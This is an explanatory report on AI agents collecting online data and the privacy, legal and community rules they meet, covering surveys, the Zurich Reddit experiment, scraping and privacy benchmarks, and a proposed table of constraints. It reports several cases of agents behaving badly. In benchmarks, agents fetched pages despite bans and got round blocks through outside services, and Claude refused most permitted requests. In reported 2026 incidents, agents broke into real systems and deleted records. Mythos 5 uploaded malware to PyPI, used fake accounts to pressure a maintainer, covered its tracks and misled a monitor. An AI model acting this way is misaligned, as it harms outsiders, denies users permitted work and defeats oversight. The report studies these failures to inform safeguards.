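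The participants included many students, so they were not a cross-section of the country. For *Actual Expectations of Privacy, Fourth Amendment Doctrine, and the Mosaic Theory*, Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz (2015) surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,400 adults. To test whether the length of surveillance matters to people as much as Alito had supposed in *Jones*, they asked about police using the GPS data from a person's car over different periods. Length mattered very little to most people, who generally either accepted both a day and a month of tracking or objected to both. Only a small minority accepted a day but objected to a month, as the mosaic theory supposes everyone does. Kagan's ruling in *Chatrie* that obtaining any amount of location data is a search fits these answers better than a rule based on the number of days would.

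*"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes, 2018), a survey of 268 Twitter users, covers posts that people had chosen to publish, which the two studies above do not. About six in ten respondents had not known that researchers use public tweets, and a majority thought researchers should not do so without permission. Their views also depended on details such as who was doing the research, what it was about and how the researchers would present the tweets. Fiesler and Proferes called the survey exploratory, and the respondents had volunteered online, so the percentages are a rough guide.

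Later researchers have used factorial vignettes to find out which details matter most. Each participant rates the acceptability of several short scenarios that differ in details such as who receives the information or for what purpose. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum (2017) did this with facts that American governments already publish, such as voter registration, criminal records and home ownership. People did not treat all of these as free to use. Their ratings varied with who wanted the information and where that person had got it.

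Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Katie Shilton (2021) applied the method to research with Facebook content. They found that people's comfort depended on the researcher's field, the type of content, the purpose and whether users knew about the collection. In 2023 the same researchers published a survey of Reddit, Instagram and dating app users. Expectations differed between the platforms, but consent had the greatest effect on all three. This is a problem for anyone who collects posts in bulk, because it is hard to get consent from everyone who wrote them.

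In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Facebook and Instagram users in Germany, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data to train AI. The privacy group noyb commissioned the survey from the Gallup Institute after Meta began training its models on Europeans' public posts. The group was campaigning against Meta at the time, and respondents may tolerate uses they don't want. Still, the European balancing test depends partly on what people reasonably expect, so a regulator could give such evidence some weight.

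None of these surveys covered an agent that reads posts for one person. In the vignette studies, who receives the information and why strongly affects people's answers, which gives some reason to think they would accept a fellow patient's agent more readily than an employer's. The studies do not show whether people care that the reader is software. People also give up nothing by saying in a survey that they value their privacy, and many who say so still post under their own names.

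### Do expectations just follow practice?

If the law protects what people expect, and people expect whatever usually happens, anyone can shrink the law's protection by intruding often enough. The law professor Anthony Amsterdam made this point in 1974 by imagining a government that announces on television every half hour that it is watching everybody. Nobody would then expect privacy, so on a literal reading of *Katz* the law would not protect it. The Supreme Court accepted in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that in such a case judges would have to ask what people ought to be able to expect, but it did not explain how they should determine this.

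In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Strahilevitz tested whether a court ruling changes how much privacy people expect. In June 2014 the Supreme Court decided unanimously in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprising and widely reported. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans just before it, just after it, and one and two years later. Expectations of phone privacy rose slightly immediately after the ruling, but only among the roughly 40% of people who had heard of it. The effect had disappeared a year later and had not returned after two years.

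This is good evidence that people don't take their expectations from court rulings. It is weaker evidence on whether daily experience shapes those expectations, which is the greater worry with agents. Someone who has never heard of a ruling would still notice if every new acquaintance seemed to have read her old posts.

Surveys can avoid some of the problem by asking separately what people think will happen and what they think should happen, since "expect" can mean either. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper 2015), a survey of about 1,500 Americans, did this and found that 58% both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. A judge who looked only at what these people predicted would wrongly conclude that they had willingly given up their privacy.

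Even the second kind of answer can shift over a generation, so no survey can remove the circularity entirely. Nissenbaum's question about the purposes of a context helps because it doesn't depend on what anyone predicts. A support group has failed at its purpose if patients are afraid to speak candidly, whether or not they expected this.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Some communities write down their norms, so nobody has to infer them. The Reddit forum r/changemyview, which anyone can read, has millions of members, who post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Its rules forbid comments written by AI unless the author discloses them.

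Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on Reddit's r/changemyview forum without telling its users. Some accounts claimed experiences that no model can have. One wrote as a male victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second model first inferred the recipient's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. In their instructions to the model, the researchers falsely said that the users had consented.

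The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, since malicious groups could do the same. They also argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, and said that a person had checked every comment before it was posted.

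The researchers had a serious case for the study, because nobody can measure how well AI persuades people in ordinary life if everyone knows a test is under way. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used material from the same forum to test how persuasive its models were without posting the models' replies on Reddit. That approach gives a less realistic result, but it doesn't deceive the forum's users.

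By posting in public, the members had agreed to let strangers read their posts and argue with them. Under American law, most would have had little recourse against an agent that only read those posts. But they had not agreed to have a program infer their politics in order to choose arguments that would persuade them. In Nissenbaum's framework, the recipient had changed from a fellow debater to a piece of software, and the terms of the exchange had changed from open argument to covert study.

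Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish. An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project in 2024 and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher and said its reviewers would be stricter in future and have researchers consult online communities before experimenting on them.

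## Do today's agents keep to these rules?

The Zurich researchers told their models to pose as people, knowing this broke the forum's rule. Most people who send an agent to a website never mention its rules, so the agent's default behavior matters a lot. Researchers have recently tested how agents behave by default when a site bans scraping and when they handle personal information. In 2026, agents also acted against real outsiders in security tests that went wrong.

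### A test on 1,895 websites

ScrapeBench gives an agent a single tool for fetching pages and measures whether it obeys sites' bans on scraping. Imperial and colleagues began with the 3,000 most visited websites of February 2026 and removed adult sites, sites not mainly in English and sites that Americans cannot reach, which left 1,895. GPT-5.2 labelled a site "explicitly prohibited" if either its terms of service or its robots.txt forbade scraping. That label applied to 1,626 sites, and the other 269 had no such ban. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with about 98% of the labels.

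They then asked six models to scrape each site's front page. The simplest prompt contained only that request. Other versions mentioned that sites have policies, told the agent to comply, linked to the rules, or included their full text, in one case with a warning about legal liability. A final version told the agent to ignore the rules. An agent counted as violating a site's ban if it fetched any of the site's pages other than the terms or robots.txt.

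The table shows how often each model left the prohibited sites alone under four of the eight requests. The last row gives the results for people who did a similar task.

| Model | Plain request | Links to the rules | Rules pasted in, with legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
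| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Human participants | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Pasting in the rules without any warning brought Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 above 70%. Few users will paste a website's terms into every request, so Imperial and colleagues suggest that model developers build such instructions in. But most agents stopped checking the website once they had a copy of its rules. Claude fetched robots.txt from every prohibited site when it had only the link, but from 1.6% of them under the legal warning. Someone could probably mislead it by pasting in false terms.

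Reading the rules did not ensure that an agent followed them. When given the links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 82.8% of the time, yet it held back from only 14.2% of the prohibited sites. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations, and in 535 of them the agent had given a reason. In about 70% of those 535, it had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as permission. In fewer than 1%, its reason was that terms of service don't bind anyone.

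These reasons fit the way websites write their rules. Of the 1,626 sites that prohibit scraping, 1,024 do so only in their terms, so an agent that relies only on robots.txt will get most of them wrong. Imperial and colleagues conclude that the agents misinterpret rules more than they reject them. That is plausible, though the agents gave no reason in more than half of the violations.

When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused 99.7% of the requests to scrape sites that prohibit it, but also 98.5% of the requests to scrape sites with no ban. Imperial and colleagues read its answers and found blanket refusals, which the words "ignore the terms" may have triggered. Claude did much better with the rules pasted in and no warning, when it refused 83.6% of the requests for prohibited sites and only 8.2% of the others.

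For comparison, 180 people recruited online each decided whether to press a "scrape" button for 15 websites. The button actually only displayed a saved copy of the page. When given the plain request, people declined to scrape 48.9% of the prohibited sites, far more than any model did. But they also declined 38.9% of the sites that had no ban, so most of their restraint was general caution. People opened the terms less often than the agents did, and those who opened them complied more often (67.1% against 55.7%).

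### What counts as a violation

A ScrapeBench violation can be a single fetch of a site's front page, which a browser also makes whenever someone visits. The label "explicitly prohibited" means the site's owner forbids scraping. A judge might not enforce that, since robots.txt is mostly a convention and terms bind only visitors who have accepted them or had fair notice. Imperial and colleagues therefore do not claim that any particular fetch broke the law.

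The label is also too broad because a robots.txt file counted as a ban if it named an AI crawler such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. An owner who refuses a company's crawler has not necessarily refused an agent acting for one person. The researchers also had the test agents identify themselves as "AcademicResearchBot", not ClaudeBot. This flaw can affect at most the 101 sites whose only ban was in robots.txt, so it does not change the overall result.

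Some of what the agents did was more serious than the label suggests. GPT-5.2 used outside services to fetch pages from about a fifth of the sites, including some that had already blocked it. Getting around a block goes further than ignoring a posted rule, because the owner has acted to keep the visitor out.

Every request used the word "scrape", which may also have affected the results. A real user is more likely to ask what a shop charges for delivery, and an agent may not connect that question with a ban on scraping, so compliance in ordinary use could be even lower. It could also be higher, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which these results do not cover.

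Testing agents on live sites was awkward because the researchers could measure violations only by causing them. They spaced out their requests to limit traffic. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI search services treat publishers, ran its main experiments on its researchers' own servers, where they set the rules.

### Which bots respect robots.txt

Crawlers have had robots.txt for much longer than agents have, and their record of obeying it is mixed. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the file on a live website and watched how bots reacted. In one version, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. In a stricter one, they asked most bots to keep to a single section of the site, and in the strictest, they asked most to stay away entirely.

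Bots were most likely to obey the request to slow down. The crawlers that complied most came from companies that help websites rank higher in search results. Crawlers for AI search services scored about 0.90 out of 1 on the delay, 0.67 on the single section and 0.35 on the full ban. They largely accepted the delay, which was a small burden, but often ignored the ban, which would have denied them the content.

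A slow bot can meet a 30-second delay without having read the file, so Kim and colleagues compared each bot's behaviour before and after the change. They could not correct for disguised bots in the same way, because their compliance scores depend on the user-agent string and a scraper posing as an ordinary browser would not appear under its own name.

### Do agents respect the people in the data?

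Rules against scraping protect a site's owner. Other recent tests apply Nissenbaum's contextual integrity to agents, some covering what an agent collects and others what it passes on.

*PrivacyPeek* (2026) examined data collection. All ten agents it tested collected data that their task did not call for, at rates from 6.77% for a small Llama model to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more of their tasks also tended to collect more, partly because an agent that gives up early opens fewer files. When only completed tasks were counted, the rate rose for every agent. A low rate can therefore mean that an agent refused or failed tasks, not that it avoided unnecessary data.

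Collecting out-of-scope information matters even if the agent's answer reveals none of it, because the information stays in the agent's context and possibly in its maker's logs. *PrivacyPeek* questioned the agents after each task, and they disclosed out-of-scope information at rates from 16.67% to 57.53%.

Sharing is harder to score, because an agent that never reveals anything is useless. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) therefore gave agents tasks across several applications that required them to share some details and withhold others. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents are much better at withholding identifiers like credit card numbers than details whose sensitivity depends on the situation, such as someone's preferences. In one of its examples, GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in ScrapeBench, committed a violation after someone in human resources asked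 it to send a candidate update using material from Gmail and Google Docs.

This kind of failure would hurt the woman with epilepsy. Software can be trained to spot a card number by its format, but "I had a seizure in March" is an ordinary sentence, and whether an agent may repeat it depends on who wrote it, where, and who is asking.

Agents can also reveal things without writing them. In *SPILLage*, Roh and colleagues (2026) ran web agents on live shopping sites. According to the summary in *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the agents overshared through actions such as clicks and navigation five times as often as through text. An agent that knows its user has epilepsy could disclose this to a shop by opening the page for seizure alarms when the user had asked for a watch.

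According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents also became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose such details. If several members of a support group send agents to it, one careless agent could make the others less careful.

These rates are hard to compare because each team sets its own definition of a leak. AgentDAM, an earlier benchmark, put sensitive data in the agent's instructions and counted any use of it as a leak, whoever received it. Nissenbaum would object, since whether a flow of information is appropriate depends partly on who receives it. Several of the tests also focus on the user's own data, though strangers are less able to protect themselves. *GapLeak* (2026) comes closer to addressing the risk to strangers, with a job application scenario in which the agent can open a file containing the names and email addresses of the applicant's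 references.

### Claude models that broke into real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to access.

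Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar, then downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

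Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The best evidence for bias is that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same data without the task history, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

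Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so a clear statement of what is off limits would probably have helped.

### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

The case most relevant to the rules of online communities came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).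 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake accounts that it used to pressure one of them. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to other people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions violated its terms of service.

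The Zurich experiment also used invented people to influence strangers, but its researchers chose that method, whereas nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. AISI had not forbidden deception, because it had not thought such an instruction was clearly necessary for a model with alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. This is only part of the explanation, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed.

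In October, AISI summarised its follow-up work in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the incident in simulation. The researchers edited the model's notes on its progress, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

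Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

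They then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common this was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
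| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero attacks are less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it predicted that the attack would fail. Anthropic's later models attacked less than Mythos 5 did, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

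Some of Anthropic's improvement may come from its later models recognising the test. They often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is uncertain for another reason. It stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet. In Anthropic's own reconstruction of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

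### Would an ordinary agent do this?

The 19 actions took place in an unusual exercise and don't show that people's shopping agents are inventing identities. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack and Anthropic's products have safeguards that the tests lacked. AISI likewise saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

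But agents also broke rules they knew about in the milder tests. GPT-5.2 read the rules of more than a thousand websites and fetched their pages anyway, and Mythos 5 could explain why an attack was wrong while carrying it out. An agent asked to find out what people say in a closed patients' group could get in by creating a false account. Asking the model beforehand whether it would do so is a poor test of what it would do several hours into the task.

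Checking an agent's reasoning has limits too. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads what a model writes while it works would have missed Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, because the model's arguments convinced the monitor that nothing was real. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

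## Which constraints should an agent respect when it gathers data or monitors?

An agent can read a rule, explain it correctly and still break it, so a company that wants good conduct has to choose the rules in advance and build them into the agent. Many of the rules come from law, but laws vary by place, and an agent reading an open forum usually cannot tell where the people posting there live. The ten constraints in the table are strict enough for most places and still allow ordinary tasks, such as comparing prices or restaurant reviews.

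In the table, "settled" means a statute or a consistent line of decisions imposes the rule in the places named, and "contested" means judges disagree or have not yet decided. Ignoring a rule marked "good practice" usually has no legal consequence. The developer is the company that makes the agent, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it, such as a letting agency.

| Constraint | Legal ground, and where it binds | Status | Who mainly carries it |
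|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a logged-in area only with the account holder's authority, and read only what that person may see | CFAA and Stored Communications Act (US), with similar hacking laws elsewhere | Settled, though the platform may also have a say | User and developer |
| Stop at a technical block or an owner's express refusal | CFAA, section 1201 of the DMCA, and contract (US) | Contested | Developer |
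| Never use a false identity to join a restricted group | Contract and the Stored Communications Act (US) | Settled in contract, contested under the Act. Police have more freedom | Developer, and any user who asks for it |
| Say that it is an agent when someone asks | AI Act (EU), and a bot law covering sales and elections (California) | Settled there, good practice elsewhere | Developer |
| Follow robots.txt and similar signals when collecting in bulk | Copyright and data protection law (EU) | Contested in the EU, good practice in the US | Whoever runs the collection |
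| Collect only what the task needs, and delete it soon | GDPR (EU and Britain) | Settled there, good practice for public data in the US | Deployer |
| Keep information in the setting it came from | GDPR limits on new purposes (EU and Britain) | Settled there for organisations, good practice elsewhere | User and deployer |
| Build no profile of a private individual, and watch nobody continuously, without a legal basis | GDPR, Article 8 of the European Convention, and the Fourth Amendment for American police | Settled for European organisations, contested for private users and American police | Whoever sets the task |
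| Take special care with faces, health, location and children | GDPR, Illinois's biometric law, *Chatrie* on location, and US children's privacy law | Settled, but each law covers only part | Developer and deployer |
| Record a private conversation only with everyone's consent | Wiretap laws (about a dozen US states) | Settled there, good practice in one-party states | User or deployer |

American law appears mainly in the rows about access because it mostly protects website owners, while European law appears mainly in the rows about what happens to information afterwards. A developer who thought only about American law would build an agent that is careful about logins but careless with people's information.

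### Getting in

A user usually authorises an agent to do less than the user's login allows. Someone who asks an agent for the date of a patients' meeting has not asked it to read the members' messages, even if one password gives access to both. Pattison and colleagues suggest extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons, to create a link between user and agent that others can audit. A site could then check that a user had authorised the agent, and for what.

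Logging in also creates a risk for everyone whose posts the agent can see, because a stranger can hide instructions in a post and the agent may follow them. As a minimum safeguard, the AEPD recommends what security engineers call the Rule of 2. An agent should not, without safeguards, combine all three of reading unchecked material from outsiders, reaching sensitive information, and acting automatically. In a closed patients' group, an agent does the first two as soon as it opens a thread, so a person should approve anything it sends or posts.

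The constraint on blocks may prove stricter than American law, since the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity against Amazon. But that ruling is narrow and did not address section 1201 or contract law. Users lose little when an agent stops at a block, because they can usually visit the site themselves. The agent should tell the user that the site refused it, so that the user can complain or shop elsewhere. If a CAPTCHA appears, the agent can hand the browser to the user, as ChatGPT agent did when a site asked for a password.

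The rule against false identities covers invented experiences as well as invented names, because a patients' group admits people based on what they say about themselves. Disclosure has a firmer legal basis in Europe than in America. Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, report that the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act took effect in August. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or sway a vote. Neither law helps forum members when an agent only reads their forum, so the agent also needs to answer the site's owner honestly.

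### What to take and how long to keep it

The EDPB advises companies that scrape for AI training to avoid websites that clearly oppose it. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a four-page summary of the advice lists robots.txt, the similar ai.txt file and CAPTCHAs as signals to stay away, and also recommends skipping sites for minors. The advice does not cover user-directed agents, but an agent that reads four hundred threads raises the same concerns, even if a user asked for the result.

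The EDPB also wants companies to define precise criteria before they collect anything, filter out categories of data they don't need, and record when they collected each item. Recording dates is useful for agents too, since a report that presents a five-year-old post as current can mislead its reader. Britain's ICO warns that organisations may define an agent's purpose very broadly so that it can handle open-ended tasks, which makes it hard to limit the agent to the data it needs.

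An agent's memory also needs limits. According to the AEPD, if it stores every case in one long-term memory, a customer could extract information about another customer by asking the right questions. Keeping a separate memory for each task would prevent most of this. Deleting everything immediately would leave organisations without the records they need to find out what went wrong and to answer people who ask what data the organisation holds. A reasonable compromise is to delete copies of pages when the task ends and keep the list of their web addresses for longer, although that list can be sensitive too.

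Whether information stays in the setting where people shared it depends mostly on what the agent does with its answer. An agent that summarises a support group's posts for one patient should not publish the summary or save it where the patient's employer can read it.

### When the subject is a person

A profile brings together facts about one person, so the constraint depends on who that person is. Voters need to compile what a senator has said and done in office. Few people have a comparable reason to compile what their neighbour has said. Monitoring needs a stricter rule than a single search, because a scheduled task continues after its user has stopped thinking about it. The first three examples below should be acceptable, and the fourth should not:

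- a woman with a restraining order has an agent check each morning whether her former husband has posted threats against her;
- a shop tracks complaints about its own products;
- a parent asks for news of a school closure;
- a man asks for a daily digest of everything his former girlfriend posts.

The woman with the restraining order is also watching a particular person, but she has a court order and only needs to know about threats, so her agent can report those and discard everything else it reads.

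Data about faces, health, location and children needs extra care, partly because an agent can produce sensitive information that isn't on any page. It can match a face, infer an illness from a prescription or work out where someone lives from the view in a photograph. By default, it is safest for an agent not to make such inferences about a private person unless the task clearly requires it. When an agent records a call, the simplest approach is to ask everyone for consent at the start, because the strictest state's law may apply.

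### Who answers for the agent?

Regulators hold organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. Leiu explains in *ICO Tech Futures report* that the ICO does not regard an agent as having legal personality, so an organisation is always responsible for its conduct. Under the Spanish authority's approach, Linklaters explains, if an agent looks something up in another organisation's register, both organisations may be controllers, each with its own duties.

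The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility onto the user or a human supervisor as a threat that organisations should guard against. This is tempting because a company can add a confirmation button and then blame whoever pressed it. Users still have some responsibility, however. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports the authority's October advice to set clear limits, give agents no permanent authorisations, and review the agents' memory and history. This advice partly makes up for a gap in the guide, which doesn't cover domestic use.

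None of this guidance creates a new body of law for agents. Egemenoglu, a Turkish law firm, counts four data protection authorities that published papers on agents between November 2025 and March 2026: the European Data Protection Supervisor, Britain's ICO, the Spanish regulator and Turkey's KVKK. Inside Privacy notes that the ICO explicitly states its paper is not guidance, although existing law still requires organisations that automate significant decisions to inform people, let them contest the result and allow a person to intervene. The G7 countries' privacy authorities discussed agents in June 2026 and committed only to keep sharing information, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Singapore's government went a little further in January and asked organisations, in a voluntary framework, to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach.

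Limiting access in advance is the most practical advice in these papers. The ICO describes connecting an agent to databases it does not need as an example of poor implementation. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) connects the regulator's report to "least privilege", the security principle that a system should have access only to what its task requires. For example, an agent without access to a patients' group cannot leak what members wrote there, even if a stranger posts instructions telling it to.

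### What AI companies' policies forbid

AI companies also set their own rules, which bind users by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorisation, or to build facial recognition databases without consent. Anthropic's 2025 policy bans using Claude to track someone's location, emotional state or communications without consent. Google's policy on generative AI bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

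OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In one of its 2025 examples, a user asks a model with web access to find everything there is to know about a named private person. OpenAI wants the model to ask who the person is and what the user is trying to achieve, because compiling a dossier can threaten someone's privacy even if every page in it is public. This approach is close to Nissenbaum's contextual view of privacy and stricter than American privacy law.

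The people in such a dossier cannot enforce these policies, and the companies can change them, so outside enforcement matters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises several global technology companies on behalf of the EU. On 4 December 2026, its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) disclosed that several of them had planned to train AI models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from users' private messages. The people who had written to those users would probably not have known. The regulator called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and told the companies that it violated the GDPR. They promised not to do it.

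The Data Protection Commission has also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on health data and other sensitive categories, though talks continue. Its statement concerns training, so it does not settle what an agent may read to answer its user.

### A landlord asks for "everything"

Suppose the woman with epilepsy applies to rent a flat. The landlord gives an agent her name and asks it to find out everything about her.

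In California, the agent could lawfully read most of what it found on open pages, including her forum post. The landlord is probably too small for the state's consumer privacy law to cover him, and that law exempts what she published anyway. If he belongs to the same neighbourhood group as she does, the Stored Communications Act probably lets his agent read it through his account. If the agent posed as a patient to enter a closed epilepsy group, it might violate the Act and would very likely violate the group's terms.

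The stronger limits come from housing law. California forbids landlords to reject applicants because of a disability or to inquire about their disabilities, religion or marital status. It is unclear whether an open web search counts as such an inquiry, but the landlord has good reason to avoid the risk. If the agent's report mentions her seizures and he then turns her down because of her income, the report is evidence that he knew about the epilepsy, so leaving the seizures out protects him as well as her.

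Tenant-screening laws may also apply. A Californian landlord who orders a report on an applicant's character or way of life from a screening company must tell the applicant in writing within three days. If the landlord rejects someone because of such a report, federal law requires the landlord to say so and name the company. It is unsettled whether an AI company counts as a screening company when its agent compiles the report. From January 2027, larger Californian landlords that fall under the state's privacy law will also have to notify applicants before letting software replace human judgement in a housing decision, and in many cases let them opt out.

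An agent that followed the ten constraints would first ask the landlord what he needs to know, which is probably whether she can pay the rent and whether she has paid it before. It would then ask her for documents or obtain a credit report through the usual channels, and it would not open the forum. California law does not require all of this, so most of what the careful agent does differently from the careless one is good practice.

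In Germany, the law requires something close to the careful version. The GDPR's household exemption does not cover a landlord choosing a tenant. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zur Einholung von Selbstauskünften bei Mietinteressent:innen* (2026), guidance from the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, divides letting into three stages and explains what a landlord may ask at each.

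| Stage | The landlord may ask for | The landlord may not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to view the flat | Her name and address, and a look at her identity card | A copy of the card, or (as a rule) details of her finances |
| She says she wants to rent it | Her occupation, employer and net income, how many adults and children will move in, any open insolvency proceedings, and eviction judgments for unpaid rent in the last five years | Her religion, ethnic origin, nationality, criminal record, pregnancy, plans for children, party membership or length of employment |
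| He has chosen her | Proof of income with irrelevant details blacked out, and a credit certificate made for renting | Contact details for previous landlords, or the full file that a credit agency holds on her |

The applicant can even answer the income question by confirming that she earns more than a certain amount. The DSK considers consent the wrong basis for a wider check, because someone who needs a home cannot freely refuse. For similar reasons, in its model questionnaire, *Orientierungshilfe zur Einholung von Selbstauskünften bei Mietinteressent:innen Anlage Musterfragbogen* (2026), the DSK tells landlords to leave out any question that is unnecessary for the particular tenancy.

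The guidance covers credit checks and questions to applicants, and does not discuss web searches. But its limits come from the GDPR's requirement that data be necessary for the purpose, which applies wherever the data comes from. So a landlord who may not ask about pregnancy probably may not have an agent search for signs of it either. Epilepsy is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Even if the woman had clearly made her epilepsy public, the landlord would have to show why he needed to know about it, and the DSK thinks only the ability to pay the rent matters when letting a flat.

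The landlord would also have to tell her what his agent had collected from other sources. He must delete rejected applicants' data when he no longer needs it, usually within six months, which leaves time for discrimination claims. The DSK generally forbids landlords to keep a blacklist of applicants who seemed troublesome or to compare new applicants with stored data. An agent that kept its memory from one vacancy to the next could create such a list without anyone deciding to make one.

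If the agent ranked the applicants and rejected some with no human involvement, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions could also apply. They cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the AEPD counts exclusion and discrimination among these effects. Refusing someone a home would probably qualify.

Germany's regulators disagree on some details. Lower Saxony's authority, LfD Niedersachsen, thinks that a landlord with a genuine housing policy may sometimes process data such as ethnic origin to keep a neighbourhood socially mixed. Landlords also break clear rules. During inspections in 2024, the same authority found property companies that had stored copies of identity cards and asked applicants unlawful questions. An agent could repeat these violations much faster, or it could prevent them if its developer built the three stages into it.

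### Should agents have legal duties of their own?

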